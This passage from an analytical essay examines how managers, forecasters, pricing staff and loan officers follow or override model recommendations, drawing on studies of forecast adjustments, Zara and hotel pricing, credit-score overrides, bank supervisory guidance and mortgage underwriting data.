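C. Jackson Grayson, a business school dean, had taught and promoted management science before he chaired the US Price Commission, part of the government's economic stabilization program, for sixteen months in the early 1970s. In a 1973 *Harvard Business Review* article, he reported that he had used none of the field's tools explicitly in that role. According to Keen, Grayson explained that managers and management scientists lived in "two separate cultures", with different goals, languages and methods and hardly any cooperation. He proposed training both groups toward a common middle ground.

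Grayson also denied that models would have led to better decisions. *Managers without Management Science?* (1975) replies with a fair question: "How does he know?" Grayson could reliably report that he hadn't used the tools, but he couldn't have observed what difference they would have made, because nobody made the same decisions with models for comparison.

Keen doubted that the proposed training would work, because managers and specialists were too busy or unwilling to learn skills of little use in their current jobs. Keen suggested that analysts adapt to the manager instead. An analyst facing a hostile manager could start with a very simple simulation for the manager to explore and test, then use the trust this built to win acceptance for a more complex model. This could well increase the use of models, but the manager would test the simple model and then accept the complex one largely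 out of trust in the analyst, as Beer had described ten years earlier.

Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of civilian operations research, thought the problem was more fundamental than communication. *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979) criticizes the field's devotion to optimization and its pursuit of objectivity. According to INFORMS (2009), the American professional society, Ackoff opened the paper by declaring American operations research "dead even though it has yet to be buried". As *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001) explains his argument, managers face what Ackoff called messes, which are tangled situations with many parties and conflicting aims. Analysts increasingly chose or distorted problems to suit their favorite techniques, so even a model that solved its problem perfectly might not solve the one the manager faced.

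Pidd adds that some analysts treated a correct calculation as proof of a correct decision and dismissed anyone who disagreed as irrational. Companies often failed to implement the results. Ackoff's argument suggests another explanation for the disagreement. If the model left out most of the mess, a manager who set it aside may have been using private information that no analyst had asked for.

Two decades later, Pidd judged Ackoff only partly right. Ackoff had never denied that models were useful for narrower tasks such as scheduling, and large optimization models had since proved valuable even in pricing strategy. The field had also spread under other names. Its graduates became credit analysts, business modelers and marketing analysts, and by 2001 few British employers outside government still used the label "operational research". Practitioners surveyed by a British commission in the 1980s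 reported little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques, but they commonly used statistics and other quantitative methods. Surveys of whether companies "used operational research" could therefore have shown a decline while the companies' reliance on models was growing.

### Models that managers call data

By 2004 Little had reversed the complaint, saying that more managers than ever were using models. He said the bad news was that many of them didn't realize it, though he asked in parentheses whether this was really bad.

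The change came from supermarket scanners, which helped multiply the marketing data available to packaged-goods companies about a thousandfold by the mid-1980s. Reports had previously covered what Little calls market status, such as sales, prices and market shares. Now they also covered market response, such as how much a promotion had lifted sales. The lift has to be estimated, because it depends on what the store would have sold without the promotion. The estimate comes from one of the embedded models whose results managers call "data". Suppose a store sells 500 boxes of cereal in a promotion week and a model estimates that it would otherwise have sold 300, so the report gives a lift of 200. If the store would really have sold 400 without the promotion, the true lift was 100 and the promotion may have lost money.

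Companies also began using software to select what managers looked at. In 1970 a standard report from the research firm Nielsen ran to 50 or 100 pages every two months, and a manager could leaf through it for anything unusual. Nobody could do that with a thousand times as much data, so companies added programs that searched for important changes and reported them. A manager can disagree with a change that the program reports, but can't override its failure to report one.

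Many managers also used the visible models indirectly. Little notes that the main hands-on users of marketing decision support systems were analysts who answered managers' questions. A manager who truthfully reported not using models might still have received model results in a memo every week.

Little expected this "creeping automation" to continue, with companies automating tasks such as weekly promotions and rebates and managers reviewing them periodically. Whether that is bad depends on who checks the models instead. Little wanted somebody to show separately that the underlying models were valid. Customers who don't know that a model exists are not much worse off if a research firm does this well, but if nobody does it, they have no reason to ask, because they think they are looking at counted sales.

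### Fisher's two modes

Fisher told Little that models end up either fully automated or in decision support, and had experience of both. The automated systems ran "untouched by human hands", for example planning delivery routes overnight for the previous day's orders. They needed a very accurate model and a powerful optimization method, but could run as black boxes after a validation phase.

Fisher preferred simple, transparent models for decision support, and most of Fisher's failures came from giving a sophisticated black box to a manager who was responsible for the result. This is one builder's experience, but people rarely make up failures of their own, and the account agrees with Little's third reason.

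In the automated mode, people test the model before it goes live, and afterwards there may be no overrides to count. A company that moves work from decision support to automation can therefore see its override rate rise while people change fewer decisions. Suppose planners review 1,000 recommendations and change 200, or 20%. The company then automates the 800 easiest, of which they had changed only 40. The planners now review the remaining 200 and change 160, so the override rate rises to 80%, although people now change only 16% of all decisions.

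### A survey of forecasters

Unlike Little's marketing managers, demand forecasters see the model's output and know that it comes from a model. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports a survey of 149 forecasters, most of them American. Only 25% of their forecasts relied on a statistical method alone, while 25% relied on judgment alone and 50% combined the two.

The quarter of forecasts based only on judgment are excluded here because there was no model to override. Of the forecasts that used a statistical method, two-thirds (50 out of 75) also used judgment. Fildes and Goodwin found a similar rate in the records of four companies, where people adjusted 75% of statistical forecasts on average. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because "combined" could also mean averaging two separate forecasts. Still, the forecasters' general account of how often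 they intervened in about 2007 seems believable.

In the survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. If 69% of all companies kept effective records, the chance that four picked at random would all lack them would be about 1%. The four were not a random sample, though, and they were based in Britain. The survey respondents probably also had a looser standard in mind than "effectively". A forecaster who types "promo" in a comment box can honestly claim to record reasons, but nobody could later tell from that word whether the adjustment was warranted.

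Even full records would need careful reading. Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters usually believed their adjustments were justified, and often they were right. But people also find explanations for random movements in sales. In one of Fildes and Goodwin's examples, a forecaster attributes a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise, then explains why the same thing didn't happen the year before.

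### What people can report about themselves

Managers can usually tell a researcher whether they asked for a model or ignored one, so what they say about not using models deserves some weight. But they can't report using a model they mistake for data. Evidence of such unrecognized use comes from people like Little, who knew how the models worked and watched managers discuss the results.

Ratification is harder to document, whether the source is a manager or an analyst. A manager who approves a forecast after a glance may sincerely believe that they would have noticed a bad one, and few people want to tell a researcher that they approve things without checking. Analysts can also miss it, because an approved recommendation looks like a success to them. Keen describes a study of 108 companies that measured the success of management science groups by the share of projects they completed and by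 the group head's own assessment. Neither measure would have shown whether a manager had examined a recommendation before approving it.

The most direct testimony about ratification in forecasting comes from an onlooker, a consultant who told Fildes and Goodwin that people in forecast review meetings tend to adjust more of the early forecasts than the later ones. According to the consultant, they get tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting, so the remaining forecasts are "simply waved through". This is an anecdote, but a company could test it by shuffling the order of products at each meeting. If the override rate still fell toward the end, the cause would be the meeting rather than the forecasts. Old minutes wouldn't be enough, because a meeting may start with the most important products, which might need more adjustment anyway.

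## Company records of forecasts, orders and prices

Forecasting, ordering and pricing systems usually store both the recommendation and the number the company finally used, so researchers can count overrides without relying on anyone's memory. If researchers also have the sales figures, they can work out whether the overrides helped. One of the largest early studies covered the four British-based companies whose review meetings Fildes and Goodwin observed. They reported that 75% of forecasts were adjusted, but adjustment habits varied widely.

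### How often planners changed forecasts

The four companies were a drug maker, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. The manufacturers forecast monthly and the retailer weekly, and the retailer supplied data on two groups of products. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) breaks down the rates.

| Company | Forecasts | Share adjusted |
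|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food manufacturer | 2,360 | 92% |
| Cleaning products maker | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 | 8% |
| All | 66,068 | 19% |

Fildes and Goodwin give almost the same figures for the food manufacturer (91%) and the retailer (about 8%). People adjusted 19% of the 60,000-odd forecasts overall, because the retailer supplied most of them and changed few, but Fildes and Goodwin present the overall share as 75%. Counting each company equally gives about 56%, and leaving out the retailer gives 72%. The 75% therefore probably covers only the manufacturers, perhaps using a slightly different set of data.

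The retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week, and Fildes and Goodwin thought the team probably lacked the time to change more of them. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the retailer's staff trusted the system more. The drug maker, by contrast, held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours.

Many of the changes were tiny. Fildes and Goodwin suspected that forecasters sometimes tweaked a number just to show that they were doing their job. That would fit the consultant's remark that people in review meetings approve the later items with little scrutiny once they feel they have done enough.

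### Raising and lowering forecasts

Fildes and colleagues compared both the system's forecast and the final forecast with actual sales to see whether the changes helped. They measured error as the gap between forecast and sales, expressed as a percentage of sales. The averages below leave out the most extreme 2% of cases.

| | Average error, system | Average error, final | Median error, system | Median error, final |
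|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Manufacturers, unchanged | 60.5% | 60.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, unchanged | 19.3% | 19.3% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

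The manufacturers' planners raised 4,013 forecasts, which increased the average error of those forecasts by 10.5 points, and lowered 3,392, which reduced the average error of those by 20.3 points. Across both groups, the average error fell by 3.6 points, the improvement that Fildes and Goodwin report for the companies other than the retailer.

If the manufacturers had banned increases and kept decreases, the average improvement over all the adjusted forecasts would have been about 9.3 points, more than twice the 3.6 points they got. The paper's figure of over 20 points is an average over the lowered forecasts alone, so it can't be compared with the 3.6. A ban would also have blocked every increase that a planner made for a good reason, such as a coming promotion.

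The percentages also make increases look worse than they were. Suppose a planner raises the forecasts for two products from 100 to 150 units, and one sells 200 while the other sells 50. The first change reduces the error by 50 units and the second increases it by 50, so they cancel out. As percentages of sales, however, the first error falls from 50% to 25% while the second rises from 100% to 200%. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, advise against using percentage errors for this purpose, partly because low sales figures distort them. The manufacturers' medians, which a few huge errors can't distort, improved for both increases and decreases.

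Counting how often planners moved a forecast in the wrong direction avoids the problem. For example, a planner who raises the system's forecast from 600 to 650 has moved it the wrong way if the company sells 580. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases and 28% of decreases went the wrong way. Another 32% of increases went the right way but too far, compared with 25% of decreases. So planners were worse at raising forecasts than at lowering them, but the difference is much smaller than it appears from the average errors.

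Of the increases that followed a wrong-way change, 43% were also in the wrong direction. Few planners should have been wrong again if the jump in sales they expected had simply come a month late.

Larger changes were more reliable. When Fildes and colleagues split the manufacturers' changes at the median size, 55% of the smaller increases and 74% of the larger ones went in the right direction. For decreases, the figures were 63% and 79%. Random guesses would be right about half the time if the system's forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, so the smaller increases contained very little information. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that planners make large changes only when they have good evidence, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. That is plausible, although nobody recorded what evidence the planners had.

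Fildes and colleagues tested whether companies should forbid small changes to forecasts by cancelling the smallest half of the changes in data they had held back. The manufacturers' average error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for increases and from 29.8% to 36.0% for decreases. Many of the small decreases had been in the right direction but not large enough, so cancelling them lost some of the benefit. The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), still found that smaller changes often damaged accuracy. Both findings can be true, because changes that often do harm can still help a little on average. The clearer drawback of small changes is the time they take.

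### The retailer's second job

At the retailer, the forecasters' increases raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were either too large or in the wrong direction. If the forecasters were trying to predict sales, they were doing serious damage and the company should have stopped them.

However, Fildes and Goodwin learned that the forecasters were often trying to predict a level of demand that sales were unlikely to exceed, so that stores wouldn't run out. If the system forecast sales of 500, a forecaster might enter 550 as enough stock for all but the busiest weeks. If the stores then sold exactly 500, the forecaster would appear in the records to have turned a perfect forecast into one with a 10% error, even though the 50 spare units were intentional.

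The figures therefore can't show whether the retailer's overrides were good or bad. That depends on the costs of disappointing a customer and of holding spare stock, and the retailer had never worked out the right balance between them. It also called the adjusted numbers "forecasts", so other managers could easily mistake them for expected sales.

The same confusion may explain some of the increases at the manufacturers, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism and the enthusiasm of sales colleagues. The drug maker preferred to forecast too high. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes evidence that forecasters allow for the risk of running out even when researchers tell them to predict only the most likely demand. The paper's own experiment had 313 participants, over 85% of them experienced forecasters. Participants were more inclined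 to forecast too high during promotions if the company had set a demanding target for keeping products in stock. Optimism and caution about running out look the same in a log, but a company would have to give optimistic forecasters better evidence and cautious ones a separate place to enter safety stock.

The systems were also weak. At the retailer, assuming that this week's sales would equal last week's was more accurate than either the system or the forecasters. In all four companies the methods were far from best practice, and nobody had tuned them properly. Some forecasters fitted their models to only six months of sales. Forecasters in these companies often overrode the systems partly because the recommendations were poor. The software also didn't make it easy to see whether earlier changes had helped, so forecasters had little chance to learn which changes to stop making.

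### A drug company in 35 countries

A second large set of records comes from the Dutch drug company Organon. Its headquarters used a statistical package to forecast each product's monthly sales from past sales, and sent the forecasts to local managers, who then made their own. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, report that the managers' forecasts differed from the model's in about 90% of cases.

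This rate is similar to the food manufacturer's 92%, but it may include forecasts that managers made without using the model's, which aren't overrides. Of the 42 managers who replied to a survey by other researchers, 22 said they didn't use the model's forecast as an input to their own. If those 22 differed from the model every time and all 42 made equally many forecasts, the other 20 would have needed to change the model's forecast about 79% of the time to produce an overall rate of 90%. So the managers who did start from the model's forecasts probably still changed most of them.

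The survey also suggests why the two groups differed from the model. Managers who used it preferred small changes and thought it missed recent events in their country. Managers who ignored it thought it consistently left out important variables, and their sales forecasts were more often higher than the model's.

Franses and Legerstee (2010) found in *Experts’ adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* that the managers' forecasts were less accurate on average than the model's at every horizon from one month to twelve. The six-month forecast mattered most to the company, which based part of the managers' bonuses on it. At that horizon the managers gave the most weight to their own contribution relative to the model's, and on one of the two error measures they did worst at around six or seven months. Nobody compared managers with and without the bonus, so it may not have caused this. But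 if higher stakes did make the managers try harder, they departed further from the model without becoming more accurate.

Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, trace the poor results to managers giving their own contribution too much weight. In about half of the combinations of country and product category, that contribution helped to explain sales, and giving it less weight made the final forecasts more accurate. Habit was also a problem. The size of a manager's departure from the model depended about three times as much on that manager's past departures as on the model's past errors, whereas a manager who overrode selectively would respond more to the model's errors.

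At Organon, large departures from the model went with large errors, whereas at the British manufacturers the larger changes were more useful. The most likely reason is that a large departure means something different in the two sets of records. A planner who normally accepts the system's number but then halves it probably has new information, while a manager who never looks at the model may differ from it by just as much without any.

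### More forecasts, and an AI system

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analyzed them in the same way. Human changes typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Increases were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while decreases, especially large ones, typically improved it.

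There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of private information, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. But the average covers very different companies. Fahimnia and colleagues quote figures from an earlier version of the analysis, in which people apparently improved the forecast for 16.5% of products in one dataset and 84.4% in another. If that reading is right, a company in the first dataset should probably have stopped its planners from changing forecasts, while one in the second should have let them continue.

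Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied a machine learning system at a large European retailer, using 30 million forecasts from 2019. Each forecast predicted one product's sales in one store on one day. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where the study took place, reports that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts. Half of those changes improved accuracy, but on average the planners did not make the forecasts more accurate.

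Very small random changes would improve a forecast about half the time, but large ones would help less often because many would overshoot. The planners had a 50% success rate even though some of their changes doubled the forecast, so they probably had some useful information but used it badly enough to cancel out its value.

One reason is that planners corrected for things the system had already taken into account, such as the weather or a discount. Suppose the system raises its usual forecast from 100 ice creams to 140 because the weekend will be hot. A planner who sees the same weather report and adds another 40 has counted the heat twice. Older systems extrapolated past sales, so a planner could safely assume that the forecast didn't account for the weather. As models take in more data, planners have to keep track of what the model includes as well as what is happening in the market. When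 planners knew about something that the system couldn't account for, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of a better forecast rose to more than 70%.

This 5%, like the British retailer's rate of about 8%, is explained by the enormous number of forecasts each retailer makes at least as well as by the quality of its model. The British retailer changed few forecasts even though its system was worse than repeating last week's sales. The gap between the manufacturers' 72% and this 5% is therefore weak evidence that people change fewer forecasts as forecasting systems improve. Separating the two explanations takes studies that follow the same kind of decision as the model improves.

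### Stock orders

Store managers can have good reasons for an override that an accuracy score would miss. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied a supermarket chain whose managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The ordering system did not account for the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves. If it proposes ten cases of pasta for Saturday, when the staff are needed at the tills, a manager may sensibly order six of them on Wednesday, even though this makes the order worse by the system's own objective.

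These overrides were useful partly because the designers learned from them what to fix. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) lists the study among several in which researchers improved an algorithm after finding out why its users departed from it.

Not all overrides have such a good explanation. Marshall Fisher and Ananth Raman described a consumer electronics company in a book. According to Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, the company gave its in-house experts a system that recommended stock levels, and after a year the experts were overriding it more than 80% of the time. Fisher and Raman blamed the company for concentrating on the technical side of the project. They may be right, but the recommendations may also have been bad.

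### Clearance prices at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara had better evidence that its system worked. Its end-of-season clearance sales last about 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager in each country decides the price cuts. In 2008 Zara tested a system that forecast demand and recommended prices to maximize revenue. Revenue from the sale rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara then introduced the system country by country but left the final decision to the managers. It expected them to follow the recommendations because their pay depended on revenue.

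In the fall and winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of the model's price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where another firm ran them as a franchise. Managers who departed from a recommendation usually chose a lower price. The median recommendation was no price change that week, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that the managers were still following their old rule of thumb, which was to cut the price of anything selling too slowly to sell out by the end of the campaign. That rule clears the shelves but doesn't necessarily maximize revenue. A store with 100 shirts earns €600 if it sells 60 of them at €10, but only €500 if it sells all of them at €5. Consistent with this explanation, managers were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra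 week that the stock would take to sell.

The old rule also saved managers effort. Under Zara's policy, two groups of products that reached the same price had to stay together for the rest of the sale. A manager who merged groups early therefore had fewer prices to set later, but the pilot had shown that merging too quickly loses revenue.

The effect of workload is hard to predict. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, an overloaded superior checks less and approves more. In the franchise countries, each additional price to set within a product group lowered the chance of an override by 1.5 percentage points, as the theory implies, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak. In the countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional price raised the chance by 2.6 points. If these effects add up, five extra prices would raise the override rate from 39% to 52% where Zara owned the stores and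 lower it from 54% to 46% in the franchise countries.

The two results are easier to reconcile if overriding can be a way to save effort. A busy manager can avoid thinking about a particular product either by accepting the system's proposal or by falling back on a familiar rule. Some of the overrides at Zara may have involved no more checking than the approvals did, although most discussions of human oversight associate inattention with approval.

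In 2011 Zara's system began to show managers how much revenue the sale had earned as a share of the stock's full-price value, the quantity the system was designed to maximize. Adherence in the franchises didn't noticeably change. In 2012 Zara added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise adherence then rose by about 9.5 points from its original 46.4%, relative to the trend in Zara's own countries. The percentage apparently meant little to managers until they had something to compare it with.

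Every country got the new screens at the same time, so this wasn't a randomized experiment. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used managers in Zara's own countries as the comparison group because they had helped to design the system. Adherence rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had adhered least, and fell by almost 5 points among the managers who had adhered most. Some of that pattern would have appeared without the new screens, because people with unusually low or high scores in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. But this tendency can't explain the rise in the overall average.

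Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013 as adherence to the model rose. The pilot gives a reason to think that higher adherence raised revenue, but other things also changed at Zara over that period. Field experiments, including one at the online fashion retailer Zalando, have since tested more directly what happens when a company lets people override a model.

### Hotel prices

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Decisions*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2021) studied about 5.5 million room prices from a group of nine mostly family-run hotels. An outside company's software recommended a price for each room type and arrival date, but the price changed only when the manager logged in and confirmed it. A manager who did nothing therefore left the recommendation unused, whereas a Zara manager who did nothing often agreed with the system, because it so often recommended no change.

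When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 85% of the time, and 95% of the time if it had moved by more than 10% since the last update. But they updated each price only about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed roughly every week. Most new recommendations therefore never reached customers, mainly because the managers had other work to do.

Both descriptions are accurate because the managers had a great deal of control over when prices changed but used very little control over the new prices. Adherence can look high or low depending on whether the researcher counts price changes or recommendations.

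Garcia and colleagues think that this arrangement also distorted the recommendations. If managers act only when the proposed change is large, a supplier that wants prices to keep up with demand has a reason to exaggerate. Their model of the managers' behavior implies that the software overstated changes by about 25% on average. They had no access to the pricing algorithm, so they inferred this from how managers behaved when they departed from its recommendations. If the inference is right, managers adopted overstated changes when they copied the recommendations, which they did 85% of the time. Garcia and colleagues estimate that, at most of the hotels, full automation would have reduced the losses from badly set prices by about 10%, mostly by updating prices more often.

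### Recommendations that nobody changed

In all these records, the hardest entries to interpret are those where the final number equals the recommendation. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that they couldn't tell whether a Zara manager who kept the recommended price had already had it in mind or had given up a different price after seeing it. A third possibility is that the manager had no price in mind and didn't look for one.

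At the British manufacturers, the system's median error, measured against sales, was 13.6% on the forecasts that planners left alone and about 20% on the ones they changed. There was a similar gap at the retailer. So people tended to leave the better forecasts alone, which suggests they were selective about what they overrode, even in companies where many of the changes were poor.

But the average error on the manufacturers' unchanged forecasts was 60.5%, far above the median, so a minority of them must have had very large errors. Using the previous month's sales as the forecast would have reduced the average error to 37.5%. Fildes and colleagues suggest that in a limited number of cases the planners left a forecast unchanged when they should have adjusted it in light of the latest sales figure. Planners might have caught these errors by comparing each forecast with the previous month's sales,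 but the records don't show whether any of them did.

Staffing numbers can sometimes show whether forecasters had time to check the forecasts they left unchanged, which the log can't show. The British retailer's four forecasters had about 6,500 forecasts each per week. If each worked 40 hours and spent four minutes on every forecast they changed, the 8% they changed would have taken nearly 35 hours. That would leave about three seconds for each of the others, enough to notice an absurd number but not to check a plausible one. The drug maker's review meetings used up to 22 person-minutes a month for each product in the study, so its planners at least had time to check the forecasts they left alone.

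## Lending records and the rules on overriding credit scores

The British retailer's forecasters could change as many forecasts as they had time for, and no outside authority objected. Loan officers have had less freedom because US bank supervisors have treated frequent overrides as a warning sign since at least 1997. A low override rate at a bank may therefore mean that staff trust the credit score, or only that the bank has told them not to override it.

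### High-side and low-side overrides

In the earlier example, a bank receives 10,000 applications, 3,000 of them below its cut-off score, and lends to 150 of those 3,000. Suppose it also declines 700 of the applicants who passed.

| | Bank lends | Bank declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the cut-off | 6,300 | 700 (high-side overrides) | 7,000 |
| Below the cut-off | 150 (low-side overrides) | 2,850 | 3,000 |

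The high-side overrides are 10% of the applicants who passed, and overrides of both kinds come to 8.5% of all applications.

A bank can track the results of its low-side overrides but mostly has to guess what would have happened without its high-side ones. Loan officers who worry about blame therefore have a reason to decline too many people.

Whether a low-side override makes sense depends on how the bank chose its cut-off. According to the FDIC manual, management weighs the revenue from approving more applicants against the extra losses. If a good loan earns $200 and a bad one loses $2,000, the bank breaks even when about 9% of loans go bad, so it should set the cut-off at the score where the predicted bad rate reaches 9%. Suppose 15% of the applicants just below that score would go bad. A loan officer whose picks from that group go bad only 12% of the time has shown some skill, but the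 bank still loses money on those loans and would make money only if the officer got the rate below 9%.

### Why supervisors wanted few overrides

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. The OCC (1997) listed "excessive overrides," in a bulletin to the banks' chief executives, among the improper uses of scoring models that its examiners had recently found. The bulletin itself gave no number for "excessive". It also told banks to review reports on how their overrides had performed.

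The FDIC's 2007 manual went further, saying that examiners should expect a bank to use overrides with "considerable caution" if its scoring system predicts losses well and reflects the risks that management wants to take. It describes a high volume of overrides as "equivalent to having no cut-off score". It accepts, however, that override rates may rise for a while when a bank changes to a new system, until people have reasonable confidence in it.

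The comparison with having no cut-off is too strong as a general rule. A bank that overrides 20% of its scores still follows the other 80%, and if its officers have good private information, the 20% may be its best decisions. But under the manual's condition that the score already works well, there are few errors to correct, so a large number of overrides probably includes many mistakes.

Supervisors also worried that overrides would make it harder to tell whether the score worked. Suppose the score predicts that 15% of loans to applicants just below the cut-off will go bad. Officers lend only to the few applicants in this band they like best, and 8% of those loans go bad. An analyst who tests the score on these loans will conclude that it predicts nearly twice the true risk, and may recommend a lower cut-off. If the bank then lends to everyone in the band, 15% of the loans will go bad. The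 bank misjudged the score because its officers chose well. It could avoid this mistake by marking overrides in its records and analyzing them separately, so the problem is a better argument for tracking overrides than for limiting them.

The third reason was discrimination. Two applicants with the same data get the same score, but a loan officer might excuse a late payment for one and not the other. *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*, a series of invited opinions from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, devoted its last installment to this risk. One contributor, the researcher and fair-lending advocate Dan Immergluck, cited the case of Deposit Guaranty National Bank, which had favored non-minority applicants when it overrode scores.

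Immergluck thought overrides could help a lender serve every part of its market, and he didn't want banks to stop using them. A scoring system might not count a long record of paying rent on time, for example, which would put some minority applicants at a disadvantage. He also warned that a lender could leave overriding to outside mortgage brokers. If brokers decide which weak applications deserve a second chance, the lender can report few or no overrides even though people are still exercising the same discretion.

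### The 10% guideline

Bankers in the 1990s heard that examiners would look for discrimination if a lender overrode more than 10% of its scores. Answering a reader's question, the trade newsletter Compliance Action (1999) called this "the word on the street", at least for OCC examiners, but said it wasn't in the examination procedures. It is also unclear what the rumored 10% is a share of. The bank in the table has an override rate of 10% if examiners count refusals of applicants who passed, and 8.5% if they count all overrides against all applications.

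Compliance Action advised lenders to start an audit when the override rate reached 5% or even less. If banks followed this advice, their loan officers had good reason to keep overrides rare, whatever they thought of the score.

The newsletter also suggested checking whether loans the score had rejected are overrepresented in collections. If they are, it wrote, the lender has concrete evidence that the system works "(and the loan officer doesn't)". That would be evidence for the score but not against the officer, because people who fail a sound score should default more often than people who pass, even when an officer has picked the best of them. The officer's picks should be compared with the break-even rate instead. In the earlier example that rate is 9%, so an officer whose picks go bad 8% of the time is making the bank money, even though those picks would be overrepresented in collections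 if only 4% of the other loans went bad.

### The guidance in late 2026

The OCC has since withdrawn its 1997 warning. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of April 17, rescinded the 1997 bulletin, its appendix, and the main guidance on model risk from 2011. The rescissions don't apply to the FDIC's manual. In June, OCC's *Credit Risk* (2026) announced that the agency had also replaced several of its lending booklets, so its older handbooks are a poor guide to what it expects now.

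The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which all three federal banking agencies adopted, replaced the 2011 guidance. It is about checking models rather than restraining the people who use them. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get things changed. Its sections on using and monitoring models don't discuss overrides of individual decisions.

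The new guidance is also much weaker than a rule. Supervisors won't criticize a bank for not complying with it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left generative AI and AI agents out of its scope because these are new and changing quickly, but they plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. So a bank that gives its loan officers a language model's credit analysis in late 2026 can't look to this guidance for how often they should disagree with the analysis.

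### Nine million mortgage applications

Most US mortgage lenders run applications through an automated underwriting system, such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, that belongs to one of the government-related mortgage programs. The system estimates the risk of default and checks whether the loan is eligible for the program. It can't use race or neighborhood. The lender doesn't have to follow its recommendation, and an underwriter, not the loan officer who helps the applicant, makes the final decision.

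In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) compared the recommendations of automated underwriting systems with lenders' decisions on almost 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 6.9% of the applications that the systems accepted and approved about 40% of those that the systems rejected.

| | Lender approves | Lender denies | Total |
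|---|---|---|---|
| System accepts | 871 | 65 | 936 |
| System rejects | 25 | 39 | 64 |

Lenders thus departed from the recommendation in 9% of cases. They were much more likely to reverse a rejection than an acceptance, but there were so many more acceptances that high-side departures outnumbered low-side ones by about 2.6 to 1. Lenders reversed 40% of the system's rejections, yet only 2.8% of the loans they approved (25 out of 896) went against the system, so either rate on its own would be misleading.

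In many of these departures, the underwriter didn't disagree with the model. The system uses the facts on the application, which the underwriter verifies later. If the applicant earns less than stated, or the house is worth less than expected, the underwriter denies a loan that the system might also have rejected with the right numbers. In low-side overrides, where the lender makes a loan the system rejected, the system may have rejected a low-risk loan because it was ineligible for the program, and the lender may be happy to make that loan and keep it.

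Lenders also apply their own tougher standards, known as overlays. A program might accept a credit score of 600 while the lender requires 640. Bhutta and colleagues found that among White applicants with similar recorded characteristics, the strictest third of lenders had a denial rate about 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient third. The stricter lenders' loans tended to perform better, so their standards probably screened out some risk.

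An underwriter who denies a loan because of an overlay is following a second rule that someone else at the company wrote. The 9% therefore combines the underwriters' own judgment with company policy. The data don't separate the two, so the figure can't be read as the rate at which individual underwriters chose to overrule the model.

The same data can be used to test the supervisors' worry about discrimination. Lenders denied Black applicants more often than comparable White applicants, by 1.8 percentage points among applications the systems accepted and by 3 points among those the systems rejected. Overall, the unexplained gaps were about 2 points for Black applicants and 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants, compared with about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants in a well-known study of the early 1990s.

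Bhutta and colleagues argue that even these gaps overstate discrimination, because lenders can see information missing from the data, such as an applicant's savings. The most lenient lenders had unexplained gaps close to zero, which supports this. But lenders often attributed the extra denials to incomplete applications or failed verification, which could also result from giving minority applicants less help with the paperwork. Supervisors had a reason to watch the human part of lending decisions, although the remaining problem looks much smaller than it did thirty years ago.

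### Changing the score instead of the decision

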